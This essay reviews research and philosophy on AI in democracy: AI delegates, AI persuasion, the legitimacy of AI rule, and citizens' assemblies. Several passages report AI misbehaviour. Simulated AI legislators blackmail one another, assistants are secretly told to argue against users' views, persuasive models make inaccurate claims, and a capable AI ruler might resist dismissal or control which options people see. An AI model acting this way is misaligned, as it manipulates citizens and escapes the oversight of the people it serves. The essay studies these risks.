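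Errors that are equally common on both sides may not change the result. If 60 per cent of people support a measure and their delegates are right three quarters of the time, 55 per cent of the delegates will vote for it, and it will still pass. Unequal errors are more dangerous. All six models in the Brazilian test predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than non-graduates. Suppose 48 per cent of voters are liberals who all support a measure, and the other 52 per cent are conservatives who all oppose it. If delegates are right 80 per cent of the time for liberals and 65 per cent for conservatives, about 57 per cent of them will vote for the measure, and it will pass even though most voters oppose it.

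*Generative AI voting* emulated AI voters in three American presidential elections and in a city's choice of local projects, and its title calls fair collective choice "resilient" to such biases. A proportional method of sharing out a city budget can limit the damage, because a group whose delegates make some mistakes may still win its share, but no counting method can do the same for the 52 per cent in a yes-or-no vote.

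Measures of accuracy can also make a delegate look better than it is. Suppose half the public answers 3 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. A delegate that answered 4 for everybody would be off by only one point each time. Many researchers would score it as 75 per cent accurate, even though it didn't distinguish between the two groups. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares people with AI copies of themselves in 19 studies, therefore also checks whether the copies' answers vary from person to person as the people's do.

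The same models may be more useful for estimating what a whole population wants. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the Brazilian participants, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions of some other participants' choices raised this to about 75 per cent. A town that could afford to interview only a few residents might learn a good deal this way without letting software vote for anyone.

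On Habermolt, an AI delegate interviews each user, keeps notes, and can then join debates and write opinions without asking the user again. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions that followed interviews, but it suggests that the delegates' opinions partly reflected the habits of their language models. Delegates would then share errors, and the jury theorem fails when errors are shared.

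Users can correct their delegates at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own delegates had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but most were probably inattentive, as Bobbio would have expected, because people who don't have time to vote are unlikely to have much time to check a thousand votes cast for them.

Matching people's stated views may not be the right goal. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws on the old distinction between a delegate, who does what constituents ask, and a trustee, who does what is best for them. It suggests also considering AI trustees, because AI may know more than voters do. An AI trustee that overruled its voter on a carbon tax might be right about the tax, but a small amount of political power would have passed from the voter to a machine.

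### Representatives at machine speed

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments will need AI representatives because other AI will act too fast for human representatives to keep up. In its example, a project would displace many people, and a powerful company's AI obtains the permits before they can respond. AI representatives could negotiate limits on the project in real time.

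Edelman and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for representatives to guess what voters would approve from their past preferences, because such representatives lack accountability and people's views change. They propose instead to give the representatives a structured record of people's values and require them to give reasons that people could audit. In one method for recording values, an AI interviews people about what they pay attention to when they face a hard choice, then asks them which considerations are wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

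However, an audit comes after the decision, and the displaced residents would want their say before it. In this example, a legislature can more simply require sixty days' notice for any permit that would displace people, no matter how quickly the company's AI fills in the forms. Machine-speed representatives make more sense when a government can't set the pace, such as during a cyberattack. Even then, a narrow mandate that people agreed to in advance would be safer than a general power to represent them.

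### Simulated governments

If AI representatives negotiated with one another, the rules they worked under might matter as much as their accuracy. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) built a small simulated state with 17 AI agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. They gave the agents painful memories and hidden agendas, then put them through a budget crisis and a water shortage.

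The agents acting as legislators threatened and blackmailed one another when rules were weak and debate was free. Srinivasan and Patapati scored such behaviour by searching for language about actions such as suppressing opponents or bypassing the legislature. The score averaged 1.85 under weak rules and 0.92 when the agents had a charter of principles. When they also had an AI mediator, it fell to 0.45, and the number of policies enacted rose from two to nine.

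This is weak evidence about human government. The charter worked by putting principles such as public welfare directly into the legislators' instructions, and a constitution has no such direct control over politicians. The score was based on how the agents talked, so part of the improvement may only be more polite language. Language models are also trained on many texts about how constitutions restrain power, and the agents may have been reproducing what those texts describe. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran few simulations and tested few kinds of institution.

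Simulations are better suited to finding faults. A designer could run a proposed voting rule ten thousand times with agents told to exploit it, and fix the loopholes the agents found before any people used it. Simulations also provide more direct evidence about future parliaments of AI delegates, because the delegates would themselves be language models. If they blackmailed one another in a simulation, that would be a good reason not to let them negotiate a budget.

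### The automated referendum

AI that helps citizens decide can also help campaigns steer their decisions. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026), a political scientist in Chile, worries most about laws that citizens propose by collecting signatures for a referendum. He has long valued these initiatives as "safety valves" that let the public act when politicians won't, but he now fears that AI will make them so cheap and frequent that they destabilise democracies.

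Altman imagines a European country in 2029. An AI with hidden backers finds widespread anxiety about immigration, drafts a law for mass deportations, and collects the signatures in days instead of years. Fake personas posing as mothers and retired soldiers argue for it in thousands of online forums. It passes with 58 per cent of the vote, and a constitutional crisis follows. Every formal step was democratic, since citizens proposed the law and voted for it. Altman calls this future "Automated Plebiscites" and contrasts it with "Augmented Deliberation", in which AI helps people think an issue through.

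Experiments support part of his scenario. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024), an overview, concluded that AI wrote persuasive messages about as well as people did. Conversations with AI have since proved more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average on a 100-point scale. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. For one model, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

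Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than a point. Supplying many facts increased it much more, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims.

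Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests around real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Smithsonian magazine reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris and Harris supporters just over two points towards Trump. The shifts were about ten points in Canada and Poland, and roughly 10 to 14 on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The Massachusetts test had only about 500 participants, but its result fits Altman's fear that initiatives are especially vulnerable, perhaps because voters have no party loyalty to guide them. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

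In these experiments, however, people agreed to talk politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use one for ordinary purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant and secretly told some of the assistants to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a referendum. People whose assistant had been neutral then had a single open conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

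In the hidden campaign, four in ten users never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to create opportunities. Among users whose assistant did argue its side, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the shift in the open conversation, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no shift. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else persuades much less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that trained a model specifically for persuasion might do better, and a one-point shift could decide a close election. Still, this is the best evidence that the large effects in paid experiments don't carry over to everyday use.

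The evidence is less reassuring about reforms that would have citizens consult AI on politics. People now seldom discuss elections with chatbots: Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Voting advice and interviews with AI delegates would make such conversations routine, and in the experiments it was open conversation that changed people's minds. Whoever controlled the interviewer could influence the views it was supposed to record.

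Collecting signatures may need less persuasion than winning a vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause. An initiative needs signatures from only a small part of the population, so finding and prompting existing supporters could be enough to get a proposal onto the ballot. The participants were again paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort.

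Altman recommends watermarks on AI-generated content, publicly run AI platforms and independent audits. Audits work well for the big chatbots, because an outsider can ask them the same questions every week and see whether the answers start to favor one side. Audits would miss a campaign that ran its own model. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, extra training raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Some protections work whatever software a campaign uses. A country could require several months between the last signature and the vote, and have a panel chosen by lottery question both sides and send every voter a page on what it found.

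## Must people decide for themselves?

Even if citizens helped by AI decide well, another ruler might decide better. Supporters of epistocracy and of handing government over to AI often assume that deciding better would give that ruler the right to rule. Some philosophers agree, because they think a government's right to rule depends on its results. Others think it also depends on how the government makes its decisions, so people may be entitled to decide for themselves even when they decide worse.

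A hypothetical case helps to compare these views. A new virus reaches a country with 8 million schoolchildren. An AI with an excellent record forecasts 20,000 deaths if all schools close for ten weeks and 30,000 if they stay open, and it proposes closing them. The national assembly hears this advice but votes to keep the schools open.

The assembly may have got the facts wrong, for example by believing that children rarely spread the virus. Or it may have accepted the forecasts and decided that closing the schools would do too much harm. Closure would save 10,000 lives but take away 80 million weeks of schooling, or 8,000 weeks for each life saved. The AI's forecasts can't settle whether saving those lives is worth losing that much schooling.

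### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how good results can justify authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's, and answers that authority is a service. A person has authority over others if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's instructions than by relying on their own judgement. A patient who wants to recover, for example, does better to take the dose a doctor prescribes than to guess. Raz judged democracy by the same test, so on his view it has no special claim to rule if something else works better.

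Citizens in a pandemic already have reasons to protect their neighbours and educate their children. If the assembly is wrong only about the facts, a parent who follows its rule may infect the grandmother they were trying to protect. On Raz's view, the AI then has a strong claim to authority.

The claim is weaker if the assembly understood the facts but disagreed about what mattered. Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. Choosing a drug dose meets this condition, but choosing a spouse doesn't, even with a good matchmaker. People who disagree about AI rule largely disagree about whether a society's biggest choices are more like choosing a dose or choosing a spouse.

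*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democracy legitimate. For example, if New Zealand's health ministry wrote better pandemic rules than Britain's, the British would be wise to copy them, but New Zealand would have no right to fine Britons who disobeyed. A defender of Raz could answer that New Zealand can't coordinate people in Britain, so a Briton who followed its rules alone would achieve little. But that answer implies that New Zealand would gain the right to rule Britain if it sent enough soldiers to enforce its rules, which is hard to believe.

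People must also be able to know that an authority meets the test. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's view on this point, arguing that passing the test gives people reason only to act *as if* the authority were legitimate. Even that would be hard to establish for an AI government. Outside economists can judge a central bank by the results it regularly publishes, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a pandemic policy that the country rejected.

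Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's argument offers AI its most promising route to legitimacy, but becomes harder to apply as the AI gets more capable. A superintelligent ruler could predict and influence the statistics that people used to judge it. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about. Raz's argument therefore works best for narrow tasks with results that people can check for themselves. For example, if an AI ran hospital rotas in half the country's regions for five years, anyone could compare death rates there with those in the other half.

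### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what a neighbour ought to eat but has no right to make the neighbour eat it.

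He thinks a claim to rule has to be acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he applies this to giving economists or graduates more votes. Even if economists know best, other citizens could reasonably doubt it, and that doubt is enough to defeat the economists' claim. The same would be true of the pandemic AI if some citizens reasonably suspected its makers of bias.

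Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also pointed out that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses*, but said that some bosses can be legitimate. In his view, majority rule has the advantage of giving everyone one vote, so nobody has to accept that their judgement is inferior.

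The weak point in Estlund's argument is the word "reasonable". Some thoughtful people object to democracy too, so if every reasonable objection counts, no government may be legitimate. If Estlund dismisses their objections as unreasonable, his argument begins to look circular, as Caplan suspected. Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy in a different way, by arguing that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, not that competence entitles them to. But that argument would justify replacing a careless assembly with a more careful one as much as replacing it with an AI.

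In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff argues against rule by experts without relying on doubts about their expertise. He argues that following an expert helps people only if it is easier than judging for themselves. In a society with many different outlooks, people would have reason to follow different experts, so no single expert would have authority over them all. This argument is strong against human experts and against AIs that disagree with one another, but it would be much weaker against a single AI that everyone had good reason to trust.

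Estlund doesn't think a fair procedure is enough either. Tossing a coin between the two pandemic policies would be fair, but few people would want to be governed that way. He therefore requires a democratic procedure to make better decisions than chance would. An assembly that refused to look at the AI's forecasts might fail this requirement, but one that studied them and still voted to keep the schools open would probably meet it.

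### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano), bases democracy on equality. Rost explains that Christiano thinks institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise, as an equal vote does. Everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests and experience, so if one group decides for everybody, the others have reason to fear that their interests count for less and have no good way to check.

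The AI might give the right weight to the lost wages of a single mother who can't work while the schools are closed, but she would have to take that on trust. If the AI published its method, she could at least see how it had treated her.

Even a published method can't settle what equality requires. If every life counts equally, saving a man of 80 is as important as saving a child of 10. If every year of life counts equally, and the man would live another 9 years and the child another 72, saving the child is eight times as important. Both rules treat people as equals in some sense, but they could lead to different policies. People need a fair way to choose between them. If an AI chose for everyone, it would be deciding the question Christiano wants citizens to decide as equals.

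Christiano's view doesn't give an assembly unlimited authority. If the majority voted to refuse hospital treatment to disabled people, it would be publicly treating them as inferiors, and on his account would lose its claim to their obedience. Courts or protesters could then rightly resist. An AI might help them, but the majority's wrongdoing wouldn't give the AI a right to govern.

### Decisions that people can't follow

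In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher worries about a more gradual loss of control. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He argues that decision-making is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

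His example is an Amazon warehouse. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products can sit side by side. This wastes less and moves stock faster, but the workers can't find anything unless the algorithm directs them. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works.

That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks a government that can punish people owes them more. In the pandemic, the AI might close schools in one town and leave them open in the next. Parents must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind that decision, such as the number of free hospital beds, though they don't need to understand every calculation. Telling them that it saves lives wouldn't be enough. An official who could overrule the AI would be little help if the official couldn't follow its reasoning either.

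Rost separates two reasons people might not understand an AI's decision. They may lack the tools to see how the AI reached it, which better research could fix, or they may be unable to understand the reasoning even when they can see every step, which no tool would fix. The second problem is likely to be common with a superintelligence, because its advantage may come from kinds of reasoning that people can't do.

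Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. Algorithms can find tax evasion that officials miss, and a well-designed one might be less prejudiced than a police officer deciding whom to search. But he expects people to face a trade-off between getting good results and understanding the decisions, and he is pessimistic about avoiding it.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, but isn't wrong in itself. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, but the minister who puts one in charge does. For example, if a human official must give parents reasons for closing a school, the minister can't avoid that duty by buying software that doesn't give reasons.

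### Someone to answer to

An AI that explained itself perfectly would still leave some people dissatisfied. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota argues that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". He draws on an idea that Francis Fukuyama took from the German philosopher Hegel, that besides comfort and safety, people want recognition as free and equal beings. Sorota thinks an AI can't give them this recognition, because it can neither respect nor disrespect anyone.

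He cites the Dutch government's use of automated systems to monitor welfare benefits, which contributed to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. But human officials also pursued these families, and Dutch judges upheld harsh demands for repayment for years. Having people in charge therefore did not guarantee recognition. The families mainly needed someone who would listen and had the power to put things right.

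In the pandemic case, recognition seems too small a benefit to justify the assembly's policy by itself. Ten thousand more families would lose someone, and although they could confront the members who had voted for the policy, most would prefer that their relatives had lived. The argument is stronger against permanent AI rule, under which people might live their whole lives without anybody in power having to answer to them.

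People can also get recognition from one another, and AI may help with this. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue. Others can then explore these accounts alongside predictions of how much support a policy has. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the system considered the decisions more legitimate and understood other people's views better. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people may accept a decision they oppose more readily when they can see whom it helps.

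### Voting for a handover

The assembly could avoid much of the conflict by delegating. It might let the AI set infection rules for 90 days, while forbidding certain measures and keeping the power to end the arrangement by a simple vote. The AI's authority would then come from the assembly, much as a central bank's authority over interest rates comes from a legislature.

Consent would have to justify much more in a referendum on a permanent handover. If 60 per cent voted in favour, the other 40 per cent would not have consented. Democracies regularly bind losing minorities, but the losers can normally campaign to reverse the result, which they couldn't do if the handover were irrevocable.

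People born later would have no say. If people vote from 18 to 78 and every age group is the same size, the electorate replaces itself over sixty years. If 60 per cent of each age group voted for the handover, those supporters would make up half the electorate after ten years and 30 per cent after thirty.

In a similar calculation in 1789, Thomas Jefferson worked out that half of all adults would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that time. James Madison replied that such frequent renewal would make government unstable, and that the living owe the dead something for the improvements they inherit. Most constitutions follow Madison and last indefinitely, but they usually let later generations amend them.

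A handoverist could answer that refusing AI rule binds future people too. If human governments allowed a catastrophe that the AI would have prevented, those people might never be born. So irreversibility alone can't be the objection. The special problem with an irrevocable handover is that it uses people's right to govern themselves to abolish that right. John Stuart Mill objected to people selling themselves into slavery for a similar reason, but voters who approved a handover would give up everyone else's right as well as their own.

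Supporters might add that later generations would surely have agreed if the AI governed well, but this replaces consent with a prediction about results, which returns to Raz's test. If the handover were revocable, later generations could judge for themselves, and they would usually keep the AI if it was as good as its supporters expected.

Voters might still dismiss the AI by mistake. If they vote every five years, with a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken dismissal each time, the chance that this happens at least once in sixty years is about 46 per cent (1 − 0.95^12). But they could reinstate the AI at the next election, provided nothing terrible had happened in between.

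A legal right to dismiss an AI is useful only if people can exercise it. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else *could* interfere at will, even if that person is a kind master who never does. Rost applies this to an AI with a limited mandate that people must regularly renew. An AI far more capable than its overseers might be able to resist dismissal, and they would depend on it choosing not to.

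Voters might also keep the vote but lose control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which an AI has no vote but decides which options people see. He adds that removing AI would be costly once it was part of many institutions.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. A falling rate could mean that people have stopped thinking or that the advice has improved. Auditors could distinguish the two by inserting some deliberately bad recommendations and checking how often people reject them.

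### What people tell pollsters

Surveys seem to disagree about whether people want AI to govern, largely because their questions differ. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked people in Britain and Japan about letting AI replace politicians' decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports a comparison between AI and government representatives. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents an American poll on human control, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the wording of its answers.

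| Survey | People and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering and colleagues | 990 in Britain, November 2024 | Support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Nearly four in five do not support it at all |
| Pickering and colleagues | 2,117 in Japan, November 2024 | The same | Average support of 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.40 in Britain |
| Collective Intelligence Project | About 3,100 worldwide, in three rounds, March to August 2025 | Whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives | 38% agree |
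| Labow | 2,140 American adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About eight in ten say "extremely" or "very" important |

These results are compatible because someone can think an AI would make better decisions and still not want it to make them, which is Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss. In Britain, graduates were more willing than others to let AI help MPs but less willing to let it replace them. The samples differ too. The British and Japanese figures leave out people who answered "Don't know", and the worldwide survey used an AI-enabled interface, which may have suited people who already liked AI.

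Two reports differ on what another figure from the worldwide survey, 58 per cent, measures. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* says it is the share of people who trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) says it is the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28 per cent for elected officials. Neither version shows that people want chatbots to rule. People trust family doctors even more than chatbots, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, but few would take that as evidence that doctors should run the country.

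Experiments also find that people prefer AI as an adviser. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany to judge decisions made by EU politicians, by AI or by both together. The participants tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate. When politicians and AI decided together, they rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided alone.

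In three studies in Britain, reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. Gudiño-Rosero cites research in which more than 60 per cent of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight and politicians the rest. He also describes elections in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, where an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022.

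People's attitudes partly follow the philosophical disagreement. König found Germans sceptical of AI in politics overall. According to Pickering and colleagues, his research showed more support among people who valued efficient government and less among those who valued participation. If AI became visibly better at governing, people who value efficiency might accept its rule long before those who value participation.

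Even if polls came to favour AI rule, that still wouldn't give AI the right to govern. Answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to anything, and most people have never lived under the arrangement they are judging. Even an overwhelming vote can fail to make a government legitimate if it is held under bad enough conditions. In 1852 about 97 per cent of French voters approved the restoration of the empire, less than a year after Louis-Napoleon had dissolved parliament by force and arrested his opponents.

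An AI ruler might not need force to win such a vote. About 43 per cent of people in the worldwide survey already use AI for emotional support or personal problems at least once a week. If the system that governed them also talked to them about their troubles, it could raise its own approval without lying. A vote on whether to keep it would be much better evidence of consent if people could first hear from critics and other AI systems outside its control.

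## Can a new order be adopted without being captured?

Somebody would have to organise any national vote on whether to keep an AI ruler, word the question and set the majority required. Choices like these have often determined whether much smaller reforms succeeded. Schneier has no plan for the transition to a new order, but expects people to exploit it. A reform is captured when a narrow group steers it to its own ends, or blocks it to protect its own position. That group may be the politicians who hold office under the old rules or the people who write the new ones.

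Several countries have asked citizens outside parliament to propose new laws or constitutions.

| Attempt | Who made the proposal | What they proposed | Who had the last word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004–05 | 160 residents, by lottery | A more proportional voting system | Voters, with a 60% threshold | 57.7% in favour, so no change |
| Iceland, 2010–13 | 25 citizens, by election | A new constitution | Parliament | No vote on the bill |
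| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 citizens, by lottery | Legal abortion | Voters | 66% in favour |
| Ireland, 2020–24 | 99 citizens, by lottery | New constitutional wording on family and care | Voters, on the government's text | 67.7% and 73.9% against |
| France, 2019–21 | 150 citizens, by lottery | 149 climate measures | President and parliament | About a fifth implemented, half in modified form |
| Chile, 2021–22 | 155 members, by election | A new constitution | Voters | 62% against |
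| Taiwan, since 2014 | Anyone who took part online | Rules on digital issues such as Uber | Government and parliament | Early influence on laws, then little |
| German-speaking Belgium, since 2019 | Panels of residents, by lottery | Policies on care, housing and schools | Regional parliament | 41 proposals from the first four panels adopted, some with changes |

### Rules set by the people in office

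British Columbia's government asked the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, whose members were chosen by lottery, how the province should elect its legislature. The members met about every other weekend for a year, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies. The assembly's website lists 50 public hearings and 1,603 written submissions. The assembly proposed the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members each, so that a party's share of seats comes closer to its share of the vote.

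The government promised to legislate if at least 60 per cent of voters agreed, but in May 2005 only 57.7 per cent voted yes. Four years earlier, almost the same share of the vote, 57.6 per cent, had given the governing party 77 of the legislature's 79 seats. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca, a record of Canada's parliament, called the threshold arbitrary and pointed out that Britain had left the EU on a simple majority.

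One argument for a higher threshold is that a narrow majority could otherwise rewrite the election rules to suit itself. But a higher threshold also protects the existing system, and the politicians who set this one owed their seats to that system. The reform never came as close to passing again. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 per cent, with 623,420 votes for and 971,353 against, according to Surf Wiki.

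Iceland's politicians kept the final decision. After the country's three big banks failed in 2008, parliament agreed to let an assembly of citizens revise the constitution. Almost 1,000 randomly chosen people met to discuss what values it should express, and voters then elected the assembly's 25 members from 522 candidates. The Supreme Court annulled that election over faults such as traceable ballots, as Ólafsson (2025) recounts in *Constitutional Reform Revisited*. Parliament then appointed the same people, except for one who declined, to a "Constitutional Council".

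The council wrote a new constitution in four months. It published a draft every week and considered 323 formal proposals from the public, according to nordics.info's *Iceland's Constitutional Revision and the "New Constitution"*. The text made natural resources national property and required anyone exploiting them to pay in full, which would have affected Iceland's powerful fishing companies. In October 2012, about two thirds of voters in an advisory referendum supported a new constitution based on this draft.

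Iceland's parliament never voted on the constitutional reform, as the University of Iceland's *Sources on the constitution* confirms. The existing constitution requires parliament to pass any amendment twice, with an election in between, so politicians could stop the reform by doing nothing.

*Constitution on Ice*, by Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who sat on the council, argues that the political allies of Iceland's oligarchs didn't contest the referendum because they could nullify the result afterwards. Ólafsson thinks the council was partly to blame. It avoided contact with parliament while it worked, and some members later demanded that parliament pass the text largely unchanged because the council represented the nation. He also notes that opponents never clearly attacked particular articles. That fits Gylfason's explanation at least as well as his own, since opponents who could keep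 the bill from a vote had no need to argue against its contents.

Neither account fully explains why voters didn't punish the parties. In a 2021 survey that Ólafsson cites, fewer than 10 per cent of voters ranked the constitution among their three most important election issues. This suggests that politicians could ignore a popular reform because they would lose few votes by doing so.

### Advice that governments can edit

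President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the French climate convention's proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum. He committed himself to 146 of the 149, according to *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021). But the German broadcaster DW reported that the climate bill contained fewer than half of them. The government, however, said that 75 proposals were already in force and the other 71 were on the way, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens' panel slams French government response*.

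Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, later traced the recommendations and found that the authorities had implemented 20 per cent, or about 30 measures, and another 51 per cent in modified form. This was more than most critics had assumed, and some of the ideas had not been part of political debate before the convention. But the government had favoured incentives over regulation, which can change what a package achieves. If citizens propose a grant for buying electric cars and a ban on the most polluting ones, a government that adopts only the grant can say it has accepted half the package, though emissions may hardly fall.

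France's record may be better than average. According to the title of a study in Pfeffer's doctoral thesis (2026), citizens' assemblies "can lead to more ambitious climate policy, but it's been rare". In Missions Publiques' *Citizens' assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, Graham Smith, who helped trace the French proposals, partly blames weak follow-up. An assembly usually disbands just when its proposals need people to defend them. This supports the Knight First Amendment Institute's argument that lasting groups of citizens matter more to democracy than occasional deliberation.

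Taiwan's online consultations, known as vTaiwan, began after mass protests in 2014. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and software called Polis groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. The process was first tested in August 2015, on how to regulate Uber. Noveck writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that over 200,000 people helped to shape 26 pieces of national legislation. But she quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create the process, as saying that the government hadn't used it for any major decisions since 2018. He said legislators didn't take the results seriously because the government didn't have to adopt them.

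The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a page by the makers of Polis, is more positive and says that officials responsible for an issue must take part. This is consistent with Hsu, because a rule can require officials to attend without requiring them to act.

Taiwan's petition site, Join, has also had some success. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* reports that a group of businesswomen collected 6,100 signatures in two weeks for easier access to menstrual cups, and that the authorities approved their proposal in 2017. That request was specific and threatened nobody powerful. Madrid's online platform did much worse. Noveck reports that residents submitted 28,000 proposals and only one became policy.

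### Voters who missed the discussion

When an assembly changes its members' minds, it also makes them less like the public they are supposed to represent. If the public then votes on their proposal, most voters will not have heard the evidence that persuaded the members.

This did little harm in Ireland's abortion referendum. In the assembly, 64 per cent had voted to allow abortion for any reason, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in 2018. Glennon (2024) points out in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* that many people already wanted reform. The assembly had also focused on one question and drafted a detailed legal framework, so voters could see what a yes vote would lead to.

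The assembly behind the 2024 referendums made 45 recommendations on subjects from domestic violence to women in politics. It wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government weakened this to a promise to "strive to support" care within families, and didn't explain what would change for carers. *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that turnout was only 44.4 per cent.

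The government had changed the assembly's wording on care, so the result doesn't show how voters would have responded to the assembly's own proposal. But all but one of the parties in parliament had backed the government's changes, according to International IDEA's *Ireland* (2024), so politicians had misjudged the public as badly as any assembly could.

At least half of the people who voted on Chile's proposed constitution in 2022 had not voted in the election for the convention that wrote it. Voting was voluntary in that election, held in 2021, and about 43 per cent took part. It was compulsory in the 2022 referendum, and turnout reached 86 per cent. *Chile's Failed Constitution* (2023) argues that the proposal was radical and out of step with most Chileans.

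The left held 71.5 per cent of the convention and needed only two thirds to approve an article, so it didn't need the right. One left-wing member, Daniel Stingo, said publicly that his side would make the big agreements because the right had lost. In 2023 Chileans elected a second body, in which the right held 66.5 per cent of the seats and needed three fifths. The right wrote a constitution that reflected its own views, and 55.7 per cent of voters rejected that too. Polls that year still found that about 60 per cent wanted a new constitution.

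The final referendums stopped two temporary majorities from capturing Chile's constitution, but they left in place the one inherited from its military dictatorship. Requiring some votes from each side might have produced a more acceptable text, but it would have let either side block everything.

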